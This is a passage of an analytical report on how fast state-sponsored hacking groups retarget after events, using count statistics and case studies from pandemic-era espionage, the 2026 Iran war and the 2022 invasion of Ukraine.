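The retasking lag ends with the first attempt, even if it fails. The time to useful theft can be much longer. In the port case, the hackers might have to write to five people before one opens the attachment, then spend weeks looking for the draft lease. Someone then has to translate it and take it to the president before the signing. The first attempt is the better date for inferring priorities because it is closer to the order. The time to useful theft matters more for judging how much harm the change can do, but outsiders rarely learn it.

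### Telling a change from chance

A single attempt on a new victim may be a coincidence, so analysts do better to count attempts over time. Suppose a group normally makes two known attempts a month on a sector, and seven come to light in a single month. If attempts happen independently of each other at a steady average rate λ, the number in a month follows the Poisson distribution:

probability of exactly k attempts = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

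Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With λ = 2, the probabilities of zero to six attempts add up to about 99.5 per cent. The probability of seven or more is therefore about 0.5 per cent, so chance would be a poor explanation for a count that high.

But the event that might have caused a retasking also makes defenders look harder. If this doubles the share of attempts they detect, they should expect four known attempts a month even if the group's activity has not changed. The probability of seven or more in a month is then about 11 per cent.

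The likelihood ratios differ just as much. Seven known attempts are most probable if the new average is seven a month. They are about 43 times as probable at that rate as at a rate of two, but only 2.5 times as probable as at a rate of four. An analyst who started with a 20 per cent probability of retasking could raise it to at most 92 per cent in the first case and 38 per cent in the second. Security companies can estimate the change in attention from their *telemetry*, the data that their products send back. If they have gained customers in the sector, for instance, they can count attempts per customer.

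Hacking attempts also tend to come in bursts, because a group that has written one good email may send it to several organisations in the same week. This makes high counts more common than the Poisson distribution allows. The negative binomial distribution can handle such counts, and the last column of this table uses it, with a variance of twice the average:

| Expected attempts in a month | Chance of 7 or more if attempts are independent | Chance of 7 or more if attempts come in bursts |
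|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 11% | 17% |

Analysts who watch many sectors will also see more false alarms. Following 20 sectors for a year produces 240 monthly counts. If each sector averages two independent attempts a month, about one of those counts will reach seven by chance.

### Dating the change from counts

Analysts can also use counts to estimate when a group changed its targets. In a *change-point* analysis, they split the record at each possible month in turn, fit one average rate before the split and another after it, and pick the split that makes the counts most probable.

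Suppose the known attempts over ten months are 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 5, 7 and 6. The best fit has the higher rate starting in month 8, with an average of two attempts a month before then and six a month afterward. These counts are about 114 times as probable with that change as with a steady rate of 3.2. Some of this advantage would appear even if the rate had not changed, because the analyst chose the month and both rates to fit the counts. The date is also imprecise, since the counts are less than five times as probable with a start in month 8 as with a start in month 6, 7 or 9. If the triggering event happened in month 7, the counts alone could not show whether the change came before or after it.

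More attention from defenders would produce the same jump in reported intrusions as more hacking, so a change-point analysis, like a single month's count, needs to be corrected for changes in that attention. It also needs a correction for late reports.

### Why recent months look quiet

Recent months nearly always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did, because many have not yet become public. Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, counted the data breaches from January 2022. By the end of that month 5 had become public, rising to 23 by the end of February and 91 by the end of the year.

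Sangari and Dallal correct for this by dividing the number of known incidents by the share that normally come to light by that age. If a quarter of incidents normally come to light within two months, 23 known incidents of that age imply a total of about 92. In their data, this correction turned an apparent decline in recent months into a rise.

Dividing the number of known breaches by the share expected to be public so far works badly for the newest month, when that share is tiny. About 5.5 per cent of the January 2022 breaches became public in the same month. Ten of the February breaches became public in February, and dividing 10 by 5.5 per cent gives an estimate of 182, but the total after a year was 77. Xu and colleagues got better results from a negative binomial model that uses the whole history of delays. Its estimates of unreported breaches were off by an average of 2.3, compared with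 14.4 for the method that insurers most often use.

Delays also change over time. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) warns that analysts who ignore this can undercount recent breaches. Among incidents that came to light relatively quickly, Sangari and Dallal found that the average delay rose from less than 60 days in early 2016 to around 140 in early 2018. In a crisis, delays might shrink instead, because security companies hurry to publish anything on the subject. A correction based on normal delays would then inflate the count for a month that was already well reported, creating a false surge.

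The correction can also make a small number of recent attempts more significant. If a sector normally has two attempts a month and a quarter of them come to light within two months, analysts should expect to know of an average of only half an attempt from a given month after that time. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of knowing of three or more would be about 1.4 per cent. An analyst who forgot the delay and expected two would calculate a probability of 32 per cent and probably ignore the attempts.

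Counts of state espionage are harder to correct in this way than counts of ordinary data breaches. Laws often require organisations to disclose the theft of personal data, while security companies can usually choose whether and when to publish what they know about spies. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues collected 207 reports for 2020 but only 74 for 2023. They suspected that the record for recent years was incomplete, which is much more plausible than a fall of nearly two-thirds in state hacking.

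### Hacking set beside political events

Researchers who compare hacking with political events can easily find coincidences, because both are so common. *Closely spaced change-point detection with an application to geopolitical shocks* (2026), a study of US–Iran tensions and the oil and gas markets, uses two measures that would help. *Event sensitivity* is the share of political events that trigger a break in the data, and *event attribution* is the share of breaks that the events account for. If a hacking group changed its targets after 8 of 10 summits but also changed them 40 other times, sensitivity would be 80 per cent and attribution at most 17 per cent.

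Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues also collected 177 news articles and found that hacking campaigns often coincided with elections, wars and the pandemic. They inferred that the attackers had already studied their targets and were waiting for a good moment. The overlap is weak evidence of waiting, because journalists are more likely to write about a hack that accompanies an election, and the researchers did not count the elections that passed without a hack.

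Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, used a stricter method, comparing 1,841 cyber attacks in the Ukrainian conflict between 2013 and 2016 with 26,289 violent events, day by day. After rebel attacks on the ground increased, violence by government forces rose and peaked about two days later, so the method could detect a quick response. They found no such link between the fighting and the hacking. They suggested that one reason was the time hackers need to study a target and write the code to attack it.

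Their result is weak evidence about espionage because most of the attacks were simple disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic. Kostyuk and Zhukov also left out three long-running malware and espionage campaigns because the intensity of those campaigns did not vary over time. Another espionage campaign, Armageddon, intensified before the ceasefire of September 2014 and then declined rapidly, which suggests that at least some spying followed events.

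Volunteers and petty criminals can react much faster. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) examines website defacements, in which hackers replace a page with their own message, around the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli sites were rarely defaced in the weeks before the attack. Defacements increased within hours of it and peaked at nearly 140 a day on 19 October, but after three weeks only about five defacers were still active. Vu and colleagues could date the defacements to the hour because defacers report their own work to public archives.

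Attempts to knock Israeli sites offline rose slightly on 8 October, but they had been going on for two months, so Vu and colleagues could not clearly connect the rise with the war. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), an earlier study by the same team, found that this type of attack on Russia did not increase until six days after the invasion of Ukraine, about a week behind the defacements. These hackers needed no orders and chose easy victims, so an analyst could expect a state group starting from nothing to move roughly this fast at best.

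Fesenko and colleagues tested whether news could help predict which organisations would suffer an incident. Using only news and podcasts, their model scored 71.4 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50, so the news contains some information about future incidents. But these include crime and protest as well as espionage, and the score combines the model's ability to predict which organisations will be affected with its ability to predict when.

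Nershi and Grossman (2024) found a way to account for changes in how closely people watch for attacks. Using data on more than 4,000 ransomware victims in 102 countries, they compared the victims of gangs based in Russia with those of gangs based elsewhere. Closer attention before elections should increase the number of known attacks by both groups. Attacks by the Russia-based gangs increased from about four months before elections, according to SC Media, a security news outlet, although Nershi noted that a spillover from other hacking might explain the trend. The gangs are criminals with, in Nershi's view, loose ties to the Russian state, so the four months don't measure how long the state takes to retask its spies. But analysts could make the same comparison for espionage by checking whether known attempts by unrelated groups on the same sector rose at the same time.

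## How quickly did state hackers turn to pandemic research in 2020?

On 31 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, China, announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. Six days later a hacking group that analysts link to Vietnam emailed a Chinese ministry. Before the end of January a hacker whom US prosecutors tie to Chinese intelligence was looking for weak points in the networks of American vaccine companies. By the end of 2020, governments and security companies had accused hackers working for China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Vietnam of pandemic-related spying.

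These hackers were serving two different intelligence requirements. One was to find out how many people were ill, how deadly the disease was and what other governments planned to do. Ministries, city governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) held that information. The other was to collect research on vaccines, drugs and tests, which laboratories and companies held. A government could want information about the outbreak as soon as it heard of it, but there was hardly any research on the virus to steal until scientists published its genome on 11 January and companies began to announce projects later that month. An analyst who treats a hacker's email to a ministry in early January as the start of spying on vaccines will greatly underestimate how long hackers took to turn to that research.

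The announcement of 31 December is the most obvious of several possible triggers for both requirements. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. A government might have issued its orders a month later if the first news didn't concern it, or earlier in December if it had good sources in Wuhan.

### APT32 and the office-equipment email

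Henderson, Roncone and colleagues at Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, described the earliest case in *Vietnamese Threat Actors APT32 Targeting Wuhan Government*, published on 22 April 2020. They believed that APT32, also known as OceanLotus, had been trying since at least January to collect intelligence on the pandemic from Chinese officials.

The first known attempt was an email sent on 6 January to China's Ministry of Emergency Management, with a tracking link that notified the senders when the recipient opened the email. If the senders were responding to a new requirement for intelligence on the outbreak, the retasking lag was at most six days.

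The email didn't mention disease, and its subject line promised the results of a tender for office equipment. That is only weak evidence that the hackers weren't after information about the outbreak, since a ministry official may have been more likely to open a message about a dull tender than one about pneumonia. The stronger reason for doubt is that APT32 had already used one of the campaign's web addresses in December, to control malicious software in attacks that probably targeted Southeast Asian countries. A group in a hurry might well reuse an old address, but the address doesn't help show when the hackers received an order.

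The choice of ministry is ambiguous too. The Ministry of Emergency Management deals mainly with industrial accidents, fires, floods and earthquakes, while the National Health Commission led China's response to the epidemic. Hackers with urgent orders to investigate a mysterious pneumonia might have started with the commission. APT32 had also been attacking Chinese organisations since 2012, according to *Did Vietnamese Hackers Target the Chinese Government to Get Information on COVID-19?* (Thayer, 2020). Henderson and colleagues themselves noted that attacks in East Asia were consistent with the group's earlier work.

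The targeting of Wuhan's city government is much stronger evidence of interest in the pandemic. Mandiant found tracking links that APT32 had prepared for recipients there, as well as for another account associated with the ministry. Wuhan is more than 1,000 kilometres from Vietnam, and in early 2020 its officials had information about the outbreak that other governments wanted. Mandiant published no dates for these links, so APT32 could have sent them on 6 January or in March. Thayer, a specialist on Vietnam at the University of New South Wales, wrote that the group attacked both the ministry and the city government on 6 January, but Mandiant had dated only the email to the ministry.

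Whether APT32 had a requirement about the outbreak by 6 January is a separate question from whether it had one by late April. Suppose an analyst puts the initial probability for 6 January at 10 per cent, and thinks an email to this ministry would have come to light with probability 0.3 if the group had the requirement and 0.1 if it was doing routine work. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the estimate to 25 per cent. For late April the analyst might start at 60 per cent, since nearly every government wanted such information by then. If attempts on the Wuhan government are 25 times as probable under the requirement as under routine work, the estimate rises to about 97 per cent. All these inputs are guesses, but the April estimate stays above 90 per cent even with a ratio of 10, while the January estimate ranges from 14 to 40 per cent as the ratio goes from 1.5 to 6.

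Mandiant interpreted the whole series of attacks as one campaign about the pandemic. Ben Read, a senior analyst at the company, thought they showed that the virus had become a priority for spies. The South China Morning Post's *Vietnamese hackers targeted Chinese state organisations for coronavirus information, say researchers* reports that he told Reuters all countries were using whatever they had, which in Vietnam's case was APT32. His explanation fits April 2020 well but is less convincing for 6 January, when China had not yet reported a death.

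On 23 April a Vietnamese foreign ministry spokesman, Ngo Toan Thang, called the accusation unfounded and said that Vietnam strictly prohibits cyberattacks. The denial is weak evidence either way, because a government would probably issue it whether or not it had ordered the hacking.

Thayer set out how the order could have come so early. Vietnamese spies might have picked up rumours of the disease in November or December, from people in China or from the Chinese-language internet. Diplomats would have asked their Chinese counterparts and learned little. Vietnam's leaders would then have told all their agencies to give the subject priority, and hacking would have been one of several methods. This is plausible for a neighbour of China that had fought SARS in 2003, but every step is conjecture. Thayer also relied on press stories that a US military medical intelligence centre had warned of the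 outbreak in late November 2019, though the centre's director had publicly denied that any such report existed. He did not know which part of the Vietnamese state APT32 belonged to, and thought the police, the army's cyber command and the communications ministry were all possible.

APT32 may have turned to the outbreak within six days of the announcement in Wuhan, but that estimate depends on one email, sent on 6 January, that the group might have sent anyway. If the email was routine, the only firm limit is Mandiant's publication date, 113 days after the announcement. APT32 very probably turned to the outbreak at some point in those 113 days. If Vietnam heard of the disease as early as late November, which is consistent with Thayer's account though Thayer does not claim it, the lag before the email was about six weeks.

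### Li Xiaoyu and the vaccine companies

The dates for the hacking of vaccine and drug research are better because prosecutors supplied them. On 21 July 2020 the United States unsealed charges against Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. CNN (2020) reported that these were the first criminal charges against foreign hackers for targeting coronavirus research. Prosecutors alleged that the two men had hacked hundreds of organisations since 2009, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for China's Ministry of State Security, with help from an officer in its Guangdong branch. Dong mostly researched victims, and Li mostly broke into their networks.

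The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) lists four occasions on which Li looked at companies working on Covid-19:

| Date in 2020 | Company | What the company had made public | What Li allegedly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 27 January | Maryland biotech firm | Research on a possible vaccine, announced less than a week earlier | Searched for vulnerabilities |
| 27 January | Massachusetts biotech firm | Research on a possible vaccine | Conducted reconnaissance on its network |
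| 1 February | California biotech firm | Research on antiviral drugs, announced one day earlier | Searched for vulnerabilities |
| 12 May | California diagnostics firm | Work on Covid-19 testing kits | Searched for vulnerabilities |

Prosecutors named none of them. *2 Chinese Nationals Accused Of Hacking COVID-19 Research* (Godoy, 2020) pointed out that the California biotech firm resembles Gilead Sciences. Gilead announced on 31 January that it was studying its drug remdesivir as a treatment, according to *DOJ Charges Chinese Hackers for Trying to Steal COVID-19 Research* (Williams).

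The charges allege that Li searched the four companies' networks for weaknesses, but not that he got into any of them. Fortune (2020) reported that it was unclear whether he had. Kissick (2020), in *Justice Department Charges Two Chinese Nationals with COVID-Related Hacking*, wrote that the pair had stolen terabytes of Covid-19 research. But the terabytes in the indictment are the alleged haul from more than ten years of hacking, and the prosecutors' table of what the men took includes weapons documents, video games and gas turbine designs but nothing on Covid-19. Whether Li got in matters less for inferring priorities than it would to the companies, because a failed attempt also shows what a hacker was looking for.

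The one-day lag may simply mean that Li saw Gilead's announcement himself. According to prosecutors, the two men found victims by reading business news sites and consulting firms' websites and by searching the web. This explanation is simpler than one in which the Chinese state reacted very quickly, with an officer in Guangdong turning the announcement into a requirement in time for Li to start the next morning.

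Prosecutors also wrote that the pair sometimes "reacted quickly to the PRC government's perceived desires". In one of their examples, the hackers targeted a pastor in Chengdu days after the provincial government banned his church. The word "perceived" suggests that Li and Dong were guessing what the ministry would like, much as i-Soon allegedly did when it hacked first and looked for a buyer afterwards. The ministry's officer helped Li in at least one other operation, giving him malware to use against a Burmese human rights group, but the charges describe no order about Covid-19. The one-day lag therefore measures how fast a freelancer with state customers could follow the news, not how long a government needs to retask a hacker.

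The customer for vaccine data was not necessarily the state either. The two men stole the source code of an unreleased video game, and threatened to publish a software company's code unless it paid them $15,000 in cryptocurrency. A Chinese drug company might have paid more for a vaccine formula than the ministry would.

Li also continued his other work. On 28 January, the day after he allegedly examined the two vaccine firms, he was inside the network of an Australian solar energy company. In March he returned to a maker of gas turbines and browsed files at a Spanish defence firm, and in April he entered a British company working on artificial intelligence and cancer. On a single day in June he looked into Hong Kong protesters' messaging services, an American defence contractor, a space company and a biotech firm that specialised in cancer. The indictment describes about 15 episodes in 2020,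 four of which involved Covid-19 research. Prosecutors chose which episodes to include, so these counts don't measure how he spent his time, but he seems to have added Covid-19 research to his existing work rather than switched to it.

The same selection makes it harder to rule out chance. Three of the biotech firms Li examined that winter were working on Covid-19, which can hardly be a coincidence if he examined only a handful, but a few would have been working on it anyway if he ran automatic searches against hundreds. The charges don't include the total number of firms. Still, the gaps of a day and of less than a week between announcement and search are hard to explain unless he was following the announcements, and searching hundreds of biotech firms in a fortnight would itself have shown a new interest, though of a different kind.

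### An order from Shanghai

In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that Italian police had arrested Xu Zewei, a manager at a Shanghai company called Powerock. The department's *Indictment* (2023), which had been sealed since November 2023, alleges that Xu "worked on taskings" from the Shanghai bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an allegation missing from the charges against Li and Dong.

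The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, published in April 2026 after Xu's first appearance in a Houston court, gives an unusually exact sequence of events. It alleges that on about 19 February 2020 Xu confirmed to an officer of the bureau that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. On about 22 February, according to the release, the officer told him to get into the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists working on Covid-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had the contents. On the public record up to the release's publication, prosecutors had not proved this account in court. Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, remained at large, and in October 2026 IBTimes UK's *US Seeks Chinese Hacker Zhang Yu Under $10M Reward Programme* reported that the United States was offering up to $10 million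 for information about him.

Xu reported the university break-in on day 50 after the announcement in Wuhan, so the lag between the announcement and the break-in was at most 50 days. The officer's order about the mailboxes came on day 53. The bureau may already have told Xu to collect Covid-19 research from American universities, in which case the officer was only choosing whose email to read first. Or Xu may have broken in for some other reason, and the officer then saw that the access would help meet a new requirement. Prosecutors say that the bureau's officers directed the hacking, which favours the first explanation. If the second is correct, an analyst who dated the retasking from the break-in would have put it slightly too early.

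The timing is also a clue to motive. Government Technology noted that the hacking began about a month before the virus was widespread in the United States. In February 2020 China had by far the world's largest outbreak, so its government urgently needed treatments at home, and it also had a commercial interest in being first with a vaccine.

Li's alleged contact worked for the ministry's Guangdong branch, and Xu's for its Shanghai bureau. Hackers with ties to two regional offices went after the same subject within four weeks of each other. Beijing may have sent a requirement to both offices, or the two groups may have read the same news and separately decided that the research would sell. Xu's case makes an order from above more likely, at least for Shanghai.

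Powerock later moved on from pandemic research. Prosecutors allege that from late 2020 Xu and Zhang took part in the mass exploitation of Microsoft's Exchange email servers, in a campaign known as HAFNIUM. Their victims included a law firm, whose mailboxes they searched for information about American policymakers.

### Iran, Russia and North Korea

Iranian hackers seem to have started soon after the outbreak reached Iran. On 2 April 2020 Reuters reported that hackers working in Iran's interests had been trying to steal the passwords of WHO staff since 2 March. The attempts began 12 days after Iran confirmed its first cases, which is probably a better trigger for Iran than the news from Wuhan. Google's *Findings on COVID-19 and online security threats*, published later in April, described activity that supported the report and fitted Charming Kitten, a group the security company Binary Defense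 describes as backed by Iran. Reuters reported in May that hackers linked to Iran had also sent a fake login page to a Gilead executive in April, about a month after the attempts on the WHO began. Iran denied involvement in both.

There is little public information about when Russian hackers turned to pandemic research. On 16 July 2020, Britain, the United States and Canada accused APT29, a group they consider part of Russia's intelligence services, of attacking organisations developing vaccines in all three countries. They said the attacks had gone on during 2020 but did not say when they began. Russia denied the accusation.

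The earliest firm date for a North Korean attack is 25 September, when Lazarus, a group widely linked to the North Korean state, broke into a vaccine developer. The security company Kaspersky found that breach and another by Lazarus, at a health ministry in late October. On 13 November Microsoft reported that two North Korean groups and a Russian one had targeted seven companies researching vaccines and treatments "in recent months", and that some of the attacks had succeeded.

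Official warnings came well after the hacking began. On 5 May British and American agencies warned that several states' hackers were attacking health bodies and medical researchers, and on 13 May the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused China in particular. The accusation came 109 days after the first date in the charges against Li. The US health department's *Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Activity* (2020), a briefing of 19 November, listed the year's announcements: a surge in Chinese hacking of healthcare in April, the accusation over Covid-19 research in May, and the charges in July. Treating those dates as the dates of the hacking would put China's turn to pandemic research three or four months too late.

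Google's analysts had identified more than a dozen state-backed groups using Covid-19 as a lure, but a lure does not show what information a group was seeking. One campaign offered US government employees free meals from fast-food chains. The hackers presumably wanted the contents of the employees' email accounts, which they would have wanted before the pandemic too. Google did not see an overall rise in state-backed phishing, and the volume was slightly lower in March than in January and February. It called the new themes "just a change in tactics". Google's only evidence of a new intelligence requirement is its separate finding that health organisations and their staff were becoming new targets.

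In the same month, Mandiant reported a global increase in cyber espionage related to the crisis. Both statements can be true, because espionage about the pandemic could rise while the total stayed flat if governments moved hackers from other work instead of hiring more. But Google was counting phishing, much of it aimed at its own users, so its figures would not include a hacker who searched a company's servers for weaknesses, as Li allegedly did.

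### The dates side by side

The lags in this table run from 31 December 2019 unless another trigger is given. Where the first attempt has no exact date, the lag is an upper limit.

| Hackers and victims | Trigger | First known attempt | Lag | Made public | Strength of evidence for a retasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Handling of the outbreak* | | | | | |
| APT32, China's emergency ministry | Wuhan announcement | 6 January 2020 | 6 days | 22 April 2020 | Weak: may be routine work |
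| APT32, Wuhan city government | Wuhan announcement | Undated | At most 113 days | 22 April 2020 | Strong on subject, poor on timing |
| Iran-linked hackers, WHO staff | Iran's first confirmed cases, 19 February | 2 March 2020 | 12 days (62 from Wuhan announcement) | 2 April 2020 | Moderate |
| *Vaccine and drug research* | | | | | |
| Li, Maryland biotech firm | The firm's own announcement | 25 January 2020 | Less than a week (25 days from Wuhan announcement) | 21 July 2020 | Strong on interest, weak on an order |
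| Li, California biotech firm | The firm's own announcement | 1 February 2020 | 1 day (32 from Wuhan announcement) | 21 July 2020 | Strong on interest, weak on an order |
| Xu, Texas university | Wuhan announcement | By 19 February 2020 | At most 50 days | July 2025 | Strongest: alleged orders from a named bureau |
| APT29, vaccine developers | Wuhan announcement | Undated | At most 198 days | 16 July 2020 | Strong on subject, poor on timing |
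| Lazarus, vaccine developer | Wuhan announcement | By 25 September 2020 | At most 269 days | December 2020 | Moderate |

The strongest case took the longest to become public. Xu allegedly reported his break-in in February 2020, but the public did not learn of it until more than five years later. At the end of 2020, anyone estimating how quickly China had turned to pandemic research could draw on Li's probes but did not know about the Shanghai bureau's orders. More charges may still be sealed, and unsealing them could lower the table's upper limits.

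These figures are too uncertain to rank the five countries by speed. North Korea's 269 days may mean that its leaders were slow to take an interest, that its hackers were busy stealing money, or only that nobody caught them earlier. Russia's 198 days are based on the date of an announcement. The evidence is best for China, where a reasonable estimate is that contractors acting on their own sense of demand took 25 days to turn to research, and that hackers under orders took at most 50. For hacking that sought information about the outbreak itself, Iran's 12 days is the shortest lag that doesn't depend on an ambiguous victim, though it would be 62 days if Iran's leaders had been worried since the first news from Wuhan.

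### Medical research before the pandemic

State hackers were stealing medical research long before Covid-19. In August 2019, FireEye's *Beyond Compliance: Cyber Threats and Healthcare* described hackers from Russia, Vietnam and especially China targeting health data and research, according to Dark Reading's *State-Sponsored Cyberattacks Target Medical Research*. Hackers from all three countries appeared again in the accusations of 2020.

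China had the longest record of hacking medical targets. HHS (2019), a US health department briefing drawing on FireEye's work, lists victims of the Chinese group APT41: a medical device company from July 2014 to May 2016, a biotech firm during a takeover in May 2015, and a cancer research organisation in 2018. CyberScoop reported that Chinese hackers targeted the cancer organisation again in April 2019, using a malicious document about a conference it had hosted. In late 2017, another Chinese group, APT10, had used documents about cancer conferences to target Japanese health organisations. FireEye's summary, reposted by HSToday, described medical research, particularly cancer research, as a continuing focus of several Chinese groups.

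FireEye offered two explanations for Chinese hacking of cancer research. Cancer is the leading cause of death in China, and the government was trying to hold down costs while extending healthcare to everyone, according to E-Commerce Times' *Chinese Hackers Eye US Cancer Research*. Stolen data might also help Chinese companies bring drugs to market before Western competitors, SecurityWeek reported. Both reasons would apply to a Covid-19 vaccine without any change in policy.

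Li and Dong fit the pattern. Four of the 13 American victims that prosecutors numbered made drugs or medical devices, and by April 2019 the hackers had allegedly stolen data belonging to all four. They took the two drug companies' data from a research and testing firm that worked for both. That data included the chemical structure of anti-infective agents and the processes for making them. Li had also broken into a US government biomedical research agency in Maryland in October 2018, so he already had experience with medical targets when he turned to vaccine firms 15 months later.

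Chinese hackers had been probing American biotech firms for years, so learning that they had probed another in January 2020 should hardly have changed an analyst's estimate of China's intelligence priorities. Two narrower facts are better evidence of a new interest within that sector: Li chose firms within days of their Covid-19 announcements, and the officer in Shanghai picked out the mailboxes of virologists and immunologists. The hackers' familiarity with the sector probably also helps to explain how quickly they turned to pandemic research.

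FireEye published examples of attempts rather than monthly counts, so there is no average against which to measure any rise in early 2020. Defenders were also paying more attention. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for instance, reported that about 200 of the 723 incidents it handled in the year to August 2020 were connected with the pandemic. That total partly reflects new attacks and partly the centre's decision to watch hospitals and vaccine laboratories more closely.

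Hackers from the other countries departed more from their usual targets. Russian military hackers had stolen athletes' medical records from the World Anti-Doping Agency in 2016, but they were trying to embarrass rivals after Russia's own doping scandal, which had little to do with science. APT29 was best known for spying on governments, so vaccine laboratories were an unusual target for it. Lazarus was best known for bank robbery and sabotage. The type of victim is therefore better evidence of a new intelligence requirement in these cases than in China's, although the evidence from dates is weaker.

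### What the spy agencies have disclosed

Intelligence services have published little about how they moved staff to work on the pandemic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave a partial account on 30 April 2020, when it announced that American agencies were "surging resources", as it said they do in every crisis, and were examining whether the outbreak had begun with infected animals or a laboratory accident. It didn't say when the surge had started or which subjects had lost staff. The statement shows only that American agencies were treating the virus as urgent by the end of April.

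The court papers on Xu reveal more about China than this statement does about the United States, because they describe an officer, a date and a list of mailboxes. But they come from an adversary, whose prosecutors selected the messages that support a conviction. A complete record might include pandemic orders from weeks earlier, or requests on quite different subjects from the same days.

Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, was unusually open about its role. In March 2020 it brought about 100,000 coronavirus test kits into the country, and Israeli officials said it was using its contacts abroad to find medical equipment that health ministries around the world were trying to buy. This retasking was as fast as most of those in the table and served a very high priority. Because the work relied on buyers, aircraft and discreet contacts in foreign governments, an analyst watching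 only for break-ins would have seen no sign of it.

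## Do wars, trade talks and industrial plans change targeting at the same speed?

The pandemic made governments want both political and scientific information within the same month. Most events create demand mainly for one kind. A war makes governments want to know what other governments will do, while a ban on chip exports makes them want chip designs and manufacturing methods. If hackers turn to political subjects in days and to technical ones in months, a foreign ministry can expect much less warning than a chip designer.

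### The Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel bombed Iran. In the second week of the war, the email security company Proofpoint published unusually exact dates for six hacking campaigns in Proofpoint's *Iran conflict drives heightened espionage activity against Middle East targets* (2026):

| Group | Suspected sponsor | First known email | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA453 | Iran | February, before the strikes | US think tank |
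| UNK_InnerAmbush | China | 1 March | Middle Eastern governments and diplomats |
| UNK_NightOwl | Unknown | 2 March | A Middle Eastern ministry |
| TA473 | Belarus | 3 March | Governments in Europe and the Middle East |
| UNK_RobotDreams | Pakistan | 5 March | Middle Eastern governments' offices in India |
| TA402 | Hamas | Early March | A Middle Eastern government body |

All six groups used lures about the war or the region's defences, so the lures don't help to tell the groups apart. Proofpoint instead compared the recipients with each group's usual targets. It concluded that several groups were using the war as a pretext for routine work and that others had shifted towards collecting intelligence on Middle Eastern governments, but it didn't say which groups were doing which.

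TA453 is the clearest case of an operation that began before the strikes. Its exchange with the think tank started in February, when someone posing as the head of research at the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, sent an invitation to a round table on air defence. TA453 then tried to steal a password by email on 8 March. An analyst who had seen only the March email could easily have mistaken it for Iran's response to the strikes. Computer Weekly's *Iran war a melting pot for other cyber threats* describes a similar case, in which another Iranian group's activity against American banks, airports and technology companies had mostly begun in February.

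TA402's targeting also looks routine, because the group has spied on Middle Eastern governments for years. UNK_RobotDreams's targeting is less clear. A Gulf state's embassy in Delhi is close to the usual targets of Pakistan's hackers, who have long watched India, but Pakistan also had reasons to want to know what the Gulf states were planning.

Proofpoint uses the prefix UNK for clusters of activity that it hasn't watched for long, so it is unclear whether UNK_InnerAmbush and UNK_NightOwl departed from their usual targets. UNK_InnerAmbush has the shortest lag in the table, one day, but it may have been emailing the same ministries in February about something else. Its email of 1 March, which offered pictures connected with the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proves only that the hackers could write a new lure overnight.

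Proofpoint had never before seen the remaining group, TA473, target Middle Eastern governments. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that the group had a new requirement about the region, and thinks that if it did, Proofpoint had a 20 per cent chance of catching the resulting emails that week. If the group starts targeting a new region about once every two years even without a new requirement, the chance of it doing so that week is about 1 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 20, and the analyst's estimate rises to 69 per cent.

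But TA473 was also emailing European governments at the time, posing as a spokesperson for the president of the European Council. It may have added some Middle Eastern addresses because a European statement on Iran would interest people there. If this makes the emails five times as likely in the absence of a new requirement, the likelihood ratio falls to 4 and the estimate to 31 per cent. The attachment seems only to have recorded who opened it, so we cannot tell from the emails what the group wanted to read.

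A seventh group, TA416, is a better example. This Chinese group, which spies on foreign ministries and embassies, began using hacked embassy accounts in the Middle East to write to other embassies there. Mark Kelly, a Proofpoint researcher, said in an interview for The CyberWire's *The spy who logged me in* (2026) that this started "about a week or so" after the war began. He was fairly confident of the motive because Proofpoint had never seen the group in the region before.

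The security company Secureworks may also have seen it there. *China-Linked BRONZE PRESIDENT APT targets Government officials worldwide* (Paganini, 2022) reports Secureworks' finding that a Chinese group targeted officials in the Middle East, Europe and South America in June and July 2022. Secureworks calls the group BRONZE PRESIDENT. Others call it Mustang Panda, a label that Proofpoint divides into two groups, one of them TA416, so the 2022 hackers may have belonged to the other group. Secureworks also inferred who the targets were partly from the political subjects of the decoy documents, so its evidence is not strong enough to overturn Kelly's reading.

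Of the seven groups, TA416 probably changed its targets because of the war, and TA473 possibly did. The lag was about a week for TA416 and three days for TA473.

### The invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within about two weeks, Google's *An update on the threat landscape* reported that Mustang Panda had sent European organisations a file named "Situation at the EU borders with Ukraine.zip". Google called this a shift from the group's usual targets in Southeast Asia.

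Proofpoint interpreted the same activity differently, as CyberScoop's *Research points to a Chinese hacking effort targeting a Russian border unit* noted. According to Defence Connect's *Chinese-state-aligned hackers targeting European diplomatic offices*, Proofpoint had watched TA416 target Europe since 2020, and the pace had risen sharply once Russian troops began massing on the border. If Proofpoint was right, the group increased an existing effort before the invasion, so a lag measured from 24 February would be negative. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of European diplomatic entities, research entities, and internet service providers* (2022) lists European diplomatic missions among the suspected victims, but places most of the victims in East and Southeast Asia. Some of those missions could therefore have been in the group's usual region.

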